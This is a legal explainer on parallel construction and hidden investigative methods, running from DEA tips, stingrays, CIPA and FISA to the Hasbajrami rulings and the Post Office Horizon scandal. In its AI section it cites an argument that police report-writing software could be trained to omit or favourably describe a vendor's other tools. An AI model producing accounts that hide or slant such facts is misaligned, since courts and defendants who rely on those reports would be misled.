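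*A Review of the Drug Enforcement Administration's Use of Administrative Subpoenas* (2019), by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, later confirmed the practice. The DEA had told agents to "parallel construct" information from two phone-record programs before using it in reports or court. In one of the programs, Hemisphere, investigators had a phone company search its records of billions of calls. The inspectors also found training materials that barred agents from sharing one program's results with prosecutors. The DEA denied using parallel construction to stop prosecutors from assessing what they had to disclose, but the inspectors did not try to verify that denial.

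Prosecutors can't disclose information that agents have kept from them. Patrick Nightingale, a former prosecutor in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, told IPS (2013) that he and his colleagues had not known that the DEA instructed agents to conceal their sources.

### How often does it happen?

The frequency of parallel construction is unknown. Robert Litt, a former general counsel of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, told Human Rights Watch that investigators used it in a small minority of criminal cases. Arthur Rizer, a former federal prosecutor who worked at SOD from 2010 to 2013, said the use of its tips in prosecutions was "a daily affair". Both could be right, because even a small share of all American prosecutions could include cases every day.

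Human Rights Watch examined records from 95 federal and state cases and interviewed 24 defence lawyers, current and former officials, and other experts. It found the cases through defence lawyers, the American Civil Liberties Union, news reports and searches of legal databases. This is a reasonable way to learn how agents carry out parallel construction, but not how often, because the sample includes cases in which the defence only suspected it and leaves out those in which nobody became suspicious. Some stops came to light by accident. In New Mexico, an officer mentioned a "whisper stop from DEA" to a dispatcher without realising that a recorder was running.

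The study also used a broad definition that includes stops that police arranged to protect an informant and that prosecutors later disclosed. Those cases are closer to *Alverez-Tejeda* than to *Wakil*, so the total of 95 is not a count of defendants whom the government permanently deceived.

### When does a second source make evidence lawful?

If agents got the original tip lawfully, the defendant usually has no grounds to suppress what police found later, although prosecutors may still have to disclose the tip. If agents got it unlawfully, the later evidence may be "fruit of the poisonous tree", which prosecutors can use only if an exception applies.

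The independent-source exception applies when police also obtained the evidence lawfully and independently of the illegal search. In *Murray v. United States* (1988), federal agents forced their way into a Boston warehouse without a warrant and saw bales of marijuana. They left, applied for a warrant without mentioning the entry, and came back to seize the drugs. The Supreme Court held that prosecutors could use the drugs if the warrant was independent of the first entry. It would not be independent if what the agents saw had prompted them to seek the warrant, or if they had told the magistrate what they saw and that had affected the decision to issue it. The Court sent the case back for a finding on why the agents had sought the warrant.

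A whisper stop based on an illegal search should generally fail that test, because police wouldn't have been following the car without the tip. The traffic offence is a separate legal reason for the stop, but it doesn't explain why an officer was waiting for that driver to commit one.

Inevitable discovery applies when police would have found the evidence lawfully anyway. In *Nix v. Williams* (1984), a detective violated a murder suspect's right to a lawyer and got him to lead police to a child's body. The Supreme Court allowed the evidence because some 200 volunteers had been searching the area and would soon have reached the spot. A traffic stop rarely fits this exception, because police stop only a minority of drivers who fail to signal and use a drug dog on even fewer.

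A defendant who uncovers a hidden source may still lose, because courts can admit evidence if its connection to an illegal search is weak enough, an exception called attenuation. In *United States v. Hassanshahi*, Homeland Security investigators used the DEA's database of phone records to find a man they suspected of violating the trade embargo on Iran. The government at first described the database only vaguely. The judge assumed that searching it had been illegal, but still allowed evidence from a later airport search of the man's laptop, partly because the two searches were too loosely connected.

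All three exceptions depend on what investigators knew and when they learned it. In *Murray*, the courts knew about the first entry, so they could examine the agents' motives. A judge who has only a report of a traffic stop has no reason to ask what investigators already knew.

### Should an agent or a judge decide?

The government's main justification is that naming a source can destroy it. Suspects who learn that police can read a certain kind of message will stop sending it, and an informant may be killed. A trial may also expose an ongoing investigation of other people. DEA trainers told agents that they had to protect intelligence sources if they wanted to keep using them.

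The Justice Department's inspectors accepted part of this argument. They found nothing inherently wrong with re-creating evidence, which they compared to checking a confidential tip by ordinary means. For example, an agent who finds a suspicious phone number through a confidential program can subpoena the phone company for the same records and use those in court. If both steps are lawful, the defendant loses little. But the inspectors said agents could not use the second source to avoid disclosure rules. If following those rules might expose a program, prosecutors could ask for a protective order, explain the problem to the judge in private, or drop the charges.

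At a 2013 hearing in California in *United States v. Lara*, Judge Elizabeth Laporte said she would be concerned if an illegal search had led the government to carry out a lawful one. The prosecutor replied that he had no concern because the independent-source doctrine covered that situation. He was probably wrong under *Murray* if the first search had prompted the second. If prosecutors act on his view without telling the court, judges have no chance to correct them.

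Critics argue that a judge should make this decision, because investigators have an interest in finding their own methods lawful. Litt cited *Roviaro v. United States* (1957), in which the Supreme Court recognised that the government may sometimes withhold an informant's identity. But *Roviaro* also supports the critics, because the Court itself weighed the need for secrecy against the needs of the defence. It reversed the conviction because the informant had been the only other participant in the alleged drug deal.

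From the early 1990s until 2013, the DEA collected records of billions of calls from the United States to countries it linked to drugs. Inspectors found no comprehensive legal analysis of whether the agency's subpoena power allowed this. One apparent reason was that officials did not expect the question to reach a court. The inspectors found that officials had failed to examine serious legal doubts, but did not conclude that the collection was illegal.

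A defendant who has no evidence of a hidden source will find it difficult to ask a judge to look for one. Some statutes require notice of intelligence surveillance, but no general rule requires the government to tell a defendant how an investigation began. Prosecutors often call requests for this information speculation, or say that an agency such as the National Security Agency (NSA) isn't part of the prosecution team. Litt thought a defendant should have to make an "affirmative showing" that intelligence surveillance may have played a part. That requirement would protect agencies from pointless searches of their files, but it would put the burden on the defendant, who knows least about how the investigation began.

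A judge can order a limited inquiry instead. In *United States v. Collins*, a case about online attacks by the activist network Anonymous, Judge Liam O'Grady asked prosecutors why they couldn't just ask the NSA. "You're acting like this is climbing Mount Everest," he told them. They agreed to make a first inquiry, but plea deals resolved most of the case soon after.

In 2019 the inspectors recommended that the Justice Department review its parallel-construction policies for the two phone-record programs and state in its training that the practice does not replace disclosure. The department agreed and said it had begun to act on both.

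### Cell-site simulators

The FBI's agreements with local police over cell-site simulators, or "stingrays", made parallel construction a contractual duty. To keep the devices secret, police had to use what one agreement called "additional and independent investigative means and methods". In 2015 the New York Civil Liberties Union won a lawsuit for records from the Erie County sheriff, including an agreement that let the FBI ask for a case to be dropped.

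Prosecutors sometimes offered lighter sentences to keep stingrays secret. In Tallahassee, Florida, Tadrae McKenzie faced at least four years in prison for using a BB gun to rob a small-time drug dealer of marijuana. A judge ordered police to show the defence the device they had used to find him. Prosecutors instead offered McKenzie six months' probation, The Washington Post reported in 2015. A similar defendant whose lawyer had never heard of stingrays would have got no such offer.

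In a Baltimore robbery case in 2014, a detective refused to explain how police had found a phone, citing an agreement with the FBI. Judge Barry Williams replied that the detective had no such agreement with the court and threatened to hold him in contempt. Prosecutors withdrew the evidence. The following April, another Baltimore detective testified that the department had used the technology about 4,300 times since 2007. Human Rights Watch cites a USA Today investigation which found that Baltimore police had used it without disclosure even to investigate harassment and stolen phones.

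Maryland's Court of Special Appeals ruled on the practice in *State v. Andrews* (2016). Police had found Kerron Andrews, a suspect in a shooting, by tracking his phone with a cell-site simulator. They had a court order for phone data, but had not told the judge about the device when they applied for it. The court held that the police needed a warrant and upheld the suppression of a gun found with Andrews. It added that a non-disclosure agreement obstructs judges if it stops police from explaining how a new kind of search works.

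Defendants, journalists and civil-liberties groups each exposed part of the practice. Daniel Rigmaiden, charged with tax fraud in Arizona, spent years in jail studying case files and public records to learn how the FBI had located his wireless device. Records requests then produced contracts and agreements, which gave other defence lawyers specific questions to ask.

In September 2015 the Justice Department began requiring its agents to get a warrant in most cases and to tell the judge about the device. This internal policy did not bind local police working on their own, but states including Washington and California passed warrant laws the same year. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of a person's past phone-location records.

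In *cell site simulators*, a collection of Techdirt posts, Cushing credits the warrant rules with much of the decline in stingray use. He also reports that in July 2026 a court refused to let federal officers run one for a month. The judge could refuse because the officers had asked for permission. Despite these reforms, the FBI was still using the secrecy agreements in 2023, according to Techdirt's *The FBI Is Still Pretending Stingrays Are Super Secret Cop Spy Tech* (2023).

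### Can an AI step disappear in the same way?

In November 2025 the Associated Press reported that the US Border Patrol was using licence-plate cameras and an algorithm to flag drivers whose routes looked suspicious. Local police then stopped some of those drivers for minor offences. Former officials said the agency had tried to keep the cameras out of police reports and court papers, and had even proposed dropping charges to avoid revealing them. The ACLU of Maine's commentary on the report notes that police often seized cash and vehicles without proof of a crime.

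In September 2026, 404 Media's *A Secretive DHS 'Predictive Policing' Unit is Analyzing Americans' Financial Habits* reported that Border Patrol teams were also analysing financial data and passing names to local police. The people stopped were not suspected of any specific crime. Gizmodo's *The U.S. Government Is Using Your Financial Data* reported that an officer in Montana stopped a driver named Olson and gave an obstructed licence plate as the reason, while the financial analysis stayed hidden. If that account is correct, the stop followed the same sequence as an SOD tip. The account does not establish whether an AI model or human analysts chose Olson.

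Some police have written instructions to hide their use of such tools. *Police Are Hiding Their Use of Flock Surveillance Cameras* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a policy from Wapello County, Iowa, that tells officers not to mention plate readers in reports "unless absolutely necessary". According to EFF, officers should instead write that they used "county resources".

Other arguments are still conjecture. In *Digital Parallel Construction*, a 2026 column for defence lawyers, Resch imagines police using AI to sharpen a blurred licence plate image. The program invents plausible characters, police trace the car, and an officer writes that he read the plate himself. Resch doesn't identify a case in which this happened. He cites *State v. Puloka*, in which a Washington judge found that AI enhancement had added false detail to a video, but the defence had openly offered that video as evidence.

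His scenario is more dangerous than an accurate wiretap tip because the lead itself may be false. Finding drugs in the car wouldn't show that the car was the one in the video. If the officer swore that he had read the plate, the defence could challenge the warrant under *Franks*, but only after discovering the enhancement. A vague affidavit can similarly hide a face-recognition search, as the one in *Tolbert* did.

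Report-writing software such as Axon's Draft One turns body-camera audio into a draft police report. In *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports*, Stanley (2026) argues that a company selling several police products could train such software to leave out its other tools, hiding their use, or to describe them favourably. He says companies have an incentive to do this but does not claim that any has.

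Missing records could make such an omission hard to prove. In September 2024, prosecutors in King County, Washington, told police they would not accept reports written with AI assistance, partly because one AI tool, Draft One, did not keep its original drafts. Resch advises defence lawyers to demand early that police preserve every version of an image or report, and to ask for each processing step in order instead of asking only whether police used AI. He also suggests looking for gaps in the official account, such as a confident identification from a video in which nobody could recognise a face.

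## How do courts handle evidence from classified methods?

Parallel construction keeps the source of evidence from the judge as well as the defendant. When prosecutors do tell a federal judge that a case involves classified information, the Classified Information Procedures Act (CIPA) usually governs what the defence may see. The separate rules for intelligence surveillance in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978 let the defence see much less.

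### Graymail

Before Congress passed the Classified Information Procedures Act (CIPA) in 1980, a former intelligence officer on trial could threaten to reveal secrets in open court, for instance by asking a witness about an undercover agent. This tactic became known as "graymail". Prosecutors could not reliably find out beforehand whether the judge would allow the question, so they had to risk exposing the secret or drop the charges. Some defendants were bluffing, but others needed the information to defend themselves. The Congressional Research Service's *Protecting Classified Information and the Rights of Criminal Defendants* (2016) describes CIPA as a way for judges to distinguish between the two.

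In a leak prosecution, the defendant may already know the secret, and the government wants to stop it from spreading. In a terrorism prosecution, the government often wants to keep the secret from the defendant too. The Classified Information Procedures Act (CIPA) uses the same procedure for both. It changes how and when a judge applies existing rules such as *Brady* and Rule 16, but creates no new right to information.

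### CIPA from discovery to trial

Section 2 lets either side ask for a meeting with the judge to set a timetable. If the government is going to share classified material, section 3 requires the judge to issue a protective order on request. Defence lawyers generally need a security clearance to read the material, and courts have appointed cleared lawyers when a defendant's own lawyers could not get clearance. Judges and jurors don't need it. The Congressional Research Service's *The Classified Information Procedures Act (CIPA)* (2024) says that defendants generally don't either, but that some courts have required them to have clearance for especially sensitive information and withheld the information from those who could not get it.

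Section 4 governs discovery. Prosecutors review the classified files for material they would normally have to disclose. The judge can then let them delete passages, or replace a document with a summary or a statement admitting the relevant facts. Prosecutors may justify this in writing to the judge alone, so the defence often has no chance to respond. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Synopsis Of Classified Information Procedures Act (CIPA)* advises prosecutors to first ask the court to "exclude as much classified information as possible", and then seek approval for summaries of the rest.

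The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, lets the government withhold classified material that is not both relevant and helpful to the defence. But whether a document is helpful often depends on what the defence plans to argue. Defence lawyers can explain their case to the judge in private, but they have to guess what the files contain.

The files may also be incomplete. Prosecutors must look for evidence favourable to the defence held by agencies "closely aligned" with the prosecution, but the Congressional Research Service found in 2016 that courts did not appear to have decided whether this duty covers information held only by intelligence agencies. In the prosecution of Lewis Libby, a former White House aide, a judge treated the CIA as closely aligned because it had freely shared other documents with the prosecutor.

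Section 5 requires defendants to give written notice of the specific classified information they expect to reveal, including in answers to questions they plan to ask. If they don't, the judge can bar them from using it. The notice keeps prosecutors from being surprised at trial, but it also shows them part of the defence in advance. In return, if the judge admits the information, the government must usually disclose the evidence it will use in rebuttal.

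The judge then holds a hearing under section 6 to decide whether the information is relevant and admissible. The defence takes part, but the hearing is closed to the public if the attorney general certifies that an open one could reveal secrets. If the judge admits the information, the government can propose a substitute that gives the defendant "substantially the same ability to make his defense". Suppose a former official accused of lying about a meeting wants to use a cable showing that the CIA already knew about it. A government admission that the CIA knew, and on what date, might serve the defence just as well without naming the agency's informant.

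### The secret or the charge

If the judge rejects the substitute, the attorney general can still forbid disclosure. The judge must accept that decision but must then dismiss the indictment, unless a smaller penalty would better serve the interests of justice. Smaller penalties include dropping some of the charges, excluding a witness's testimony or deciding a disputed fact against the government. Section 7 lets the government appeal before any disclosure, while a defendant who loses normally has to wait until after a conviction to appeal.

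The government can therefore keep its secret, but it may have to give up the charge. This happened in the case of Joseph Fernandez, a former CIA station chief in Costa Rica, who was charged with lying about efforts to supply Nicaraguan rebels. The trial judge ruled that Fernandez needed to reveal classified details about CIA stations and projects to defend himself. Attorney General Dick Thornburgh refused to allow their disclosure, even though the independent counsel prosecuting the case wanted to go to trial. The judge dismissed the case in 1989, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal the next year.

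The trial judge imposed smaller penalties on the government in the case of Zacarias Moussaoui, who was charged with conspiring in the attacks of 11 September 2001. Moussaoui wanted testimony from captured al-Qaeda members, but the government refused to produce them. In 2003 the judge barred prosecutors from seeking the death penalty or presenting any evidence linking him to the attacks. An appeals court lifted both penalties and told her to prepare written substitutes for the testimony from the prisoners' interrogations. CIPA did not directly apply to the witnesses, but both courts used it as a guide. Moussaoui later pleaded guilty.

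These penalties give prosecutors a strong reason to offer a fair substitute, but they apply only after a judge has found that the defence is entitled to the information. If the judge wrongly decides under section 4 that a document would not help the defence, the government can withhold it without penalty, and the defence may never know that it exists.

### Playpen and United States v. Michaud

The FBI faced a similar choice over a hacking tool it used in 2015 to identify visitors to Playpen, a hidden website for sharing child sexual abuse images. The FBI had seized the site and kept it running for about two weeks. The operation led to at least 350 arrests in the United States, and many defendants asked to see the tool's code.

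One of them was Jay Michaud, a school employee in Washington State. His lawyers had received part of the code but wanted the rest, to check whether the tool had done only what the warrant allowed and whether it could have left his computer open to someone else. In February 2016 Judge Robert Bryan ordered the government to disclose the remaining code under a protective order. He thought it was fair for a defendant caught by hacking to ask how the FBI had done it.

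The government refused and explained its reasons to Bryan in private. He concluded that it had good grounds to keep the code secret, but that Michaud still had a right to see it. He therefore excluded the evidence from the tool and everything police had found in the resulting search of Michaud's home. In March 2017 prosecutors asked the court to dismiss the charges, saying that they had to choose between disclosure and dismissal and that disclosure was "not currently an option". They kept the right to charge him again if that changed.

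Bryan reached this result mainly through Rule 16, not CIPA, so a judge can impose the same choice without relying on that 1980 law. Other judges did not impose it because they ruled that the missing code was immaterial. In *United States v. Matish* (2016), a Virginia judge noted that the defence could examine the code that had collected the identifying data, along with a record of the data sent to the FBI. He considered it speculative to claim that the missing part had altered the defendant's computer.

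Both positions have some force. The record of the data helped check whether the FBI had identified the right computer, and images found later on a defendant's own devices are evidence of guilt however the police found the address. But that record could not show everything the tool had done to a computer, and a defendant can offer little more than speculation about code that the defense's expert cannot read. Because judges were divided, the government also risked little by refusing to disclose the code. It lost the Michaud prosecution but protected a tool on which hundreds of other prosecutions depended.

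### What cleared lawyers can't ask their clients

A defense lawyer with a security clearance can compare a government summary with the original, look for contradictions and argue against prosecutors before the judge. But the lawyer may not be able to discuss the document with the defendant, who may be the only person who knows whether it is true.

Suppose a classified report says a defendant met a bomb-maker in Istanbul on 4 May. The defendant might know that the man was a cousin with the same name as the bomb-maker, or that someone else was using the defendant's passport. The lawyer can ask general questions about trips to Turkey, but a question about that man on that day could reveal the report's contents. The defendant may not realise that the cousin matters, so may never mention him.

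In a case over the 1998 bombings of two US embassies in East Africa, Wadih El-Hage argued that such a restriction violated his right to counsel. The Second Circuit rejected the claim in 2008. The Congressional Research Service explains that the government had declassified or conceded facts the judge considered relevant, and that his lawyers could discuss those with him. This compromise is reasonable if the judge can recognise which facts are relevant, but in the Istanbul example, the cousin's name might not appear anywhere in the file.

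The government has less freedom when it uses classified evidence to prove guilt. In *United States v. Abu Ali* (2008), jurors saw complete versions of two classified documents that the defendant had seen only in edited form. The appeals court held that the government may not hide evidence from a defendant and then show it to the jury. It still upheld the conviction because the other evidence was strong enough to make the error harmless.

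### Private review under FISA

FISA authorizes two main kinds of surveillance. For the traditional kind, the government must persuade a judge of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court that there is probable cause to believe the target is a foreign power or its agent. Under Section 702, added in 2008, the court instead approves categories of intelligence and a set of procedures for up to a year, and the NSA chooses the individual targets, who must be foreigners abroad. The ACLU (2026) puts the number of targets at more than 300,000. When a target emails someone in the United States, the government collects that email too.

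If prosecutors use evidence from either kind of surveillance, the defendant can ask the trial judge to suppress it. The attorney general then usually declares that disclosure or an adversarial hearing would harm national security. The judge reviews the surveillance papers alone and may share them with the defence only if this is "necessary to make an accurate determination" of whether the surveillance was legal.

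Under FISA, the judge considers whether the court needs the defence's help to decide correctly if the surveillance was lawful, not whether the defendant can still mount a defence, as under CIPA's rule on substitutes. Judges almost always decide that they don't need help. In January 2014 a Chicago judge became apparently the first to order disclosure to defence lawyers, who in this case had security clearances. Their client, Adel Daoud, was a young man accused of trying to set off what he thought was a car bomb. The Seventh Circuit reversed the order within months, after reading the papers itself and finding the surveillance lawful.

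Judge Ilana Rovner agreed with that result but pointed out that a defendant who can't read the application has almost no way to show that an officer lied or was reckless, as *Franks v. Delaware* requires. A judge who reads it alone has no independent knowledge of the facts.

A judge reading a surveillance application alone can check whether it meets the legal standard, but is poorly placed to notice a missing fact. Judges of the surveillance court approved four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found at least 17 significant errors or omissions in them. One was the FBI's failure to tell the judges that Page had given the CIA information about his contacts with Russian intelligence officers, a fact Page himself knew. Because Page was never charged with a crime, the mistakes came to light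 through an internal investigation rather than a motion to suppress.

### The duty to give notice

A defendant needs to know about the surveillance before asking for any of this. FISA requires the government to give notice if it intends to use evidence "obtained or derived from" the surveillance against someone whose communications it collected. The word "derived" matters because intelligence often starts an investigation without appearing at trial. For example, an email collected under Section 702 might help the FBI get a traditional FISA order, which then produces the evidence.

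For five years after 2008, prosecutors disclosed only the later step in such cases, not the role of Section 702 surveillance. This became embarrassing after *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), in which the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Section 702 because the lawyers and campaigners suing could not show that anyone had monitored them. Solicitor General Donald Verrilli had assured the Court that defendants would receive notice and could bring their own challenges, but he later learned that prosecutors were not giving notice of Section 702's role. The Justice Department changed its policy, and in October 2013 it sent the first notice to Jamshid Muhtorov, a refugee from Uzbekistan facing terrorism charges in Colorado. It later sent notices to other people, including some who had already been convicted.

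In *United States v. Moalin* (2020), the Ninth Circuit held that the Fourth Amendment also requires notice when prosecutors intend to use evidence obtained or derived from foreign-intelligence surveillance of a defendant. Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego taxi driver, and three other men had been convicted of sending money to the Somali militant group al-Shabaab. After the trial, officials defending the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records cited the case as a success. The court held that the bulk collection had violated FISA and might well have been unconstitutional.

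Moalin still lost his appeal. The judges read the classified record, which he could not read, and decided that the phone records had not tainted the evidence, so the lack of notice had not harmed him. Officials' public statements had helped his appeal, but the judges said that any contrary impression those statements gave was inconsistent with the classified record.

The Tenth Circuit was less receptive in Muhtorov's appeal a year later. It found no recognised due-process right to be told which specific techniques the government used in a foreign-intelligence investigation. A defendant's best protection is therefore still the notice that FISA requires, but the government initially decides whether its evidence was "derived" from the surveillance.

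### United States v. Hasbajrami

Police arrested Agron Hasbajrami, a lawful permanent resident of the United States, in September 2011 at John F. Kennedy airport in New York as he boarded a flight to Turkey. Prosecutors said he planned to join a terrorist group in Pakistan, and they told him they had evidence from traditional FISA surveillance. He pleaded guilty to attempting to provide material support to terrorists and received fifteen years in prison.

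Hasbajrami was already serving his sentence after pleading guilty when the government revealed that some of its FISA evidence had come from earlier collection under Section 702. Judge John Gleeson let him withdraw his plea because he had made it without knowing that he could challenge this collection. Gleeson then refused to suppress the evidence. Hasbajrami pleaded guilty again, but this time kept the right to appeal.

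#### The 2019 appeal

On appeal, the judges asked about searches of data already collected, a separate step from the collection itself. Agencies store what they collect under Section 702 in databases, and FBI agents can search them using an American's name or email address. Critics call this a "backdoor search" because the government could not have targeted the American under Section 702. At the 2018 hearing, the government would neither confirm nor deny that anyone had run such searches on Hasbajrami. EFF reported that one judge asked why it wouldn't say, since the court needed to know whether it had to rule on the searches.

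In *United States v. Hasbajrami* (2019), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit largely upheld the government's collection of emails between foreigners abroad and people in the United States. The court held that the government may keep these emails if it is lawfully monitoring the foreigner. But it considered a later search of the stored emails a separate event under the Fourth Amendment that had to be reasonable in its own right. The record was too "sparse" to decide whether the searches had been reasonable, so the court sent the case back.

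#### The warrant ruling

In *United States v. Hasbajrami*, Judge DeArcy Hall (2025) held that agents' searches of material collected under Section 702 had required a warrant. Her opinion became public, heavily redacted, on 21 January 2025. She compared the searches to a search of a mobile phone. The Supreme Court held in *Riley v. California* (2014) that police generally need a warrant to search a phone, even if they lawfully took it during an arrest. Because Section 702 is supposed to avoid targeting Americans, she thought it would be "paradoxical" to let agents search the results for Americans at will.

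The government relied on the foreign intelligence exception to the warrant requirement. DeArcy Hall accepted that the searches had served a purpose beyond ordinary law enforcement, but the government also had to show that getting a warrant would have hindered that purpose. Agents had run dozens of searches over many months, and stored emails were not about to disappear. FISA also lets agents begin surveillance in an emergency and seek approval afterwards.

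She nevertheless refused to suppress the evidence. She applied the good-faith exception because the searches took place in 2011, when agents could not have known that a court would require a warrant, and because the government said they had followed procedures approved by the surveillance court. Hasbajrami argued that FISA itself required suppression, but the judge held that FISA's remedy covers only violations of the statute, not of the Constitution.

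Hasbajrami's cleared lawyers had also asked to see the government's unredacted papers. DeArcy Hall refused, describing the record as minimal and straightforward. It consisted of written declarations, the longest 21 pages, which mostly left out the search terms and the results. The lawyers could not rely on CIPA either, because it gives a defendant no separate right to classified information.

The judge found the record too thin to justify the searches but complete enough for her to rule without help from the defence, and these findings are hard to reconcile. The lack of defence input did not hurt Hasbajrami on the warrant question, because the government had the burden of proof and lost. It may have mattered more on the question of good faith, because his lawyers could not test the claim that agents had followed the approved procedures.

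The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement for Certain FISA 702* (2026) notes that this was the first court to require a warrant for such searches. The surveillance court had reached the opposite conclusion in 2024. Croner (2025) called the ruling flawed and said it had made the rules less clear. Judge DeArcy Hall limited the ruling to this case and did not consider a 2018 amendment that requires the FBI to get a court order before viewing results in some ordinary criminal investigations.

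The Second Circuit heard a second appeal on 28 April 2026, and no decision had appeared by early December. The court could uphold the result on good faith alone, without deciding whether the searches needed a warrant. The late notice led to two appeals and a finding that the government had violated Hasbajrami's rights, but his conviction still stands.

### Congress and the expiry of Section 702

Section 702 was due to expire on 20 April 2026, eight days before that hearing. The main dispute in Congress was also about warrants for searches using Americans' names. Supporters of a warrant rule said the searches evaded the Fourth Amendment. Intelligence officials replied that they often run these searches at the start of an inquiry, before they have probable cause. In 2024, a proposed warrant requirement had failed in the House on a 212–212 vote.

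Guariglia (2026) recounts in *The 702 Ultimatum* that Congress postponed the Section 702 deadline while it argued. Democratic support collapsed after President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a mortgage official, as temporary head of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. On 11 June the House failed to pass another extension, and Senate Democrats blocked a short-term bill. The law lapsed the following night, for the first time since 2008, according to EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026).

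The surveillance continued because the surveillance court had approved new procedures on 17 March 2026, which remain valid for a year even if the law behind them expires. The Brennan Center cites a 2008 precedent in which Yahoo refused to comply with an order after an earlier law had lapsed. The court ruled that the order was still valid, and Congress later strengthened the provision the court had relied on.

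In November 2026 Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner, senior Democrats on the intelligence committees, were pressing to renew Section 702 before the new Congress met. Sledge (2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*) reported that Senator Ron Wyden opposed renewal without major reforms. Baratta (2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*) reported that supporters hoped to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill. Laperruque (2026, *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*) accused the administration of unlawfully withholding a court opinion criticising its use of the program.

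A warrant requirement would make FBI agents get a judge's approval before searching Americans' stored messages, but the judge would still hear only from the government. Unless Congress also changed FISA's disclosure rules, a defendant who later received notice would still have to challenge the search without reading the warrant application.

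## How have European courts dealt with undisclosed methods?

In England and Wales, a criminal court presumes that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not, so prosecutors can use its records without first proving that the software is sound. The Post Office relied on such records to convict hundreds of people who ran its branches, while it and its software supplier withheld evidence of faults from the defendants. Other European cases concern messages that police or intelligence agencies collected by methods they would not explain.

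### Post Office Horizon

Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, English law once required a party relying on a computer-produced document to show that the computer had been "operating properly", or that any fault had not affected the document. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), the Law Commission, an official law-reform body, recommended repealing the rule in 1997, and the presumption replaced it in 2000. The commission thought the rule was impractical for complex systems, and that most computer errors would either be obvious or come from data-entry mistakes.

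If a defendant can show that the software may have malfunctioned, the prosecution must prove that it worked. But the defendant needs evidence of a fault to raise that doubt, and the software's owner or supplier usually holds that evidence.

#### From a shortfall to a conviction

The Post Office began installing Horizon, accounting software supplied by Fujitsu, in 1999. Self-employed subpostmasters ran the branches. Horizon recorded a branch's transactions and calculated how much cash and stock the branch should have. If the subpostmaster counted less, Horizon showed a shortfall. The contract made subpostmasters liable for losses caused by their own carelessness or error, but the Post Office also treated unexplained shortfalls as their debts.

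A subpostmaster could keep trading into the next accounting period only by making up the shortfall or declaring that the accounts balanced. Horizon had no function for disputing the figure. Some subpostmasters paid from their savings, while others recorded cash they did not have. If auditors later found the cash missing, investigators treated the false entry as a sign of theft. The Post Office demanded the money, investigated the alleged crimes, chose the charges and brought the prosecutions itself.

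Jo Hamilton, who ran a village branch in Hampshire, was charged with theft even though the Post Office's investigator had found no evidence that she stole anything. She pleaded guilty to false accounting after prosecutors agreed to drop the theft charge. They had insisted that she repay about £36,000 and not blame Horizon for the loss. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases involving Horizon, about 700 of them prosecuted by the Post Office.

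Seema Misra, a subpostmaster in Surrey, contested a charge of stealing about £74,000, and her lawyers repeatedly asked for information about Horizon's faults. The prosecutor told the jury that she would have noticed if the computer had gone wrong, and the Law Commission had made a similar assumption. In 2010 the jury convicted her, and she was pregnant when the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison.

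#### What the Post Office and Fujitsu knew

Fujitsu kept records of individual incidents and a Known Error Log, which described faults in Horizon and how support staff should deal with them. Around the time of Misra's trial, Post Office and Fujitsu staff met to discuss a fault that had caused discrepancies at about 60 branches. According to a note of the meeting, news of the fault could affect current legal cases and give branches "ammunition to blame Horizon for future discrepancies". Fujitsu staff could also alter a branch's accounts remotely without the subpostmaster knowing, though the Post Office denied this for years.

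In July 2013 a barrister advised the Post Office that a Fujitsu engineer whose evidence it had used in prosecutions knew about faults and had not told the courts. The Post Office did not disclose this advice to the people convicted. Lawyers for those appealing received it in late 2020.

The logs became available through a civil lawsuit that Alan Bates, a former subpostmaster, brought with 554 others. The Post Office at first resisted disclosing the Known Error Log. Once experts for both sides could study it and the incident records, they agreed there was strong evidence that between 12 and 29 faults had caused lasting discrepancies in branch accounts. In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser ruled that the original version of Horizon had not been "remotely robust". Subpostmasters who faced criminal charges alone lacked the claimants' funding from outside investors and the broad disclosure rules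 of civil litigation.

#### How the convictions were undone

Criminal courts quashed the first six convictions in December 2020. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 more, including Hamilton's and Misra's, in *Hamilton v. Post Office*. It held that the Post Office's failures to investigate and disclose Horizon's problems had made fair trials impossible, and that the prosecutions were an affront to justice. It upheld three other convictions because those prosecutions had not depended on Horizon's reliability.

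Individual appeals were slow, and some people were unwilling to go back to court. By January 2024, when a television drama made the scandal a national political issue, courts had overturned fewer than 100 convictions. Parliament then passed the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024, which quashed most of the rest in England, Wales and Northern Ireland on 24 May. Scotland passed its own law. Ministers accepted the risk that the Act would clear some people who had stolen money, because the alternative was to leave many innocent people waiting for years.

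The Act did not cover prosecutions by the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which, with the Post Office's support, had prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters over benefits fraud. In July 2026, Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* reported criticism of how slowly the department was reviewing these cases.

#### Would a different rule have helped?

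The Court of Appeal based its decision on the Post Office's failure to disclose evidence that undermined its case. The presumption never excused that failure, but it let prosecutors start by assuming that Horizon was right, and it made requests for error records look speculative.

Restoring section 69 might not have changed much. Courts had interpreted it leniently, and in 1993 the House of Lords accepted a store detective's evidence that a shop's tills were working. A Fujitsu employee could probably have given similar evidence about Horizon. A stronger rule would require prosecutors to produce the error log, since a witness can sincerely give a general assurance that a system works and still leave out the relevant fault.

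Between January and April 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for views on the presumption. PROBabLE Futures, a research project on AI in criminal justice, replied that both section 69 and the presumption were outdated because police now use programs whose outputs are only probabilities. Such a program can operate as designed and still give the wrong answer, so proof that it was "operating properly" would not be enough.

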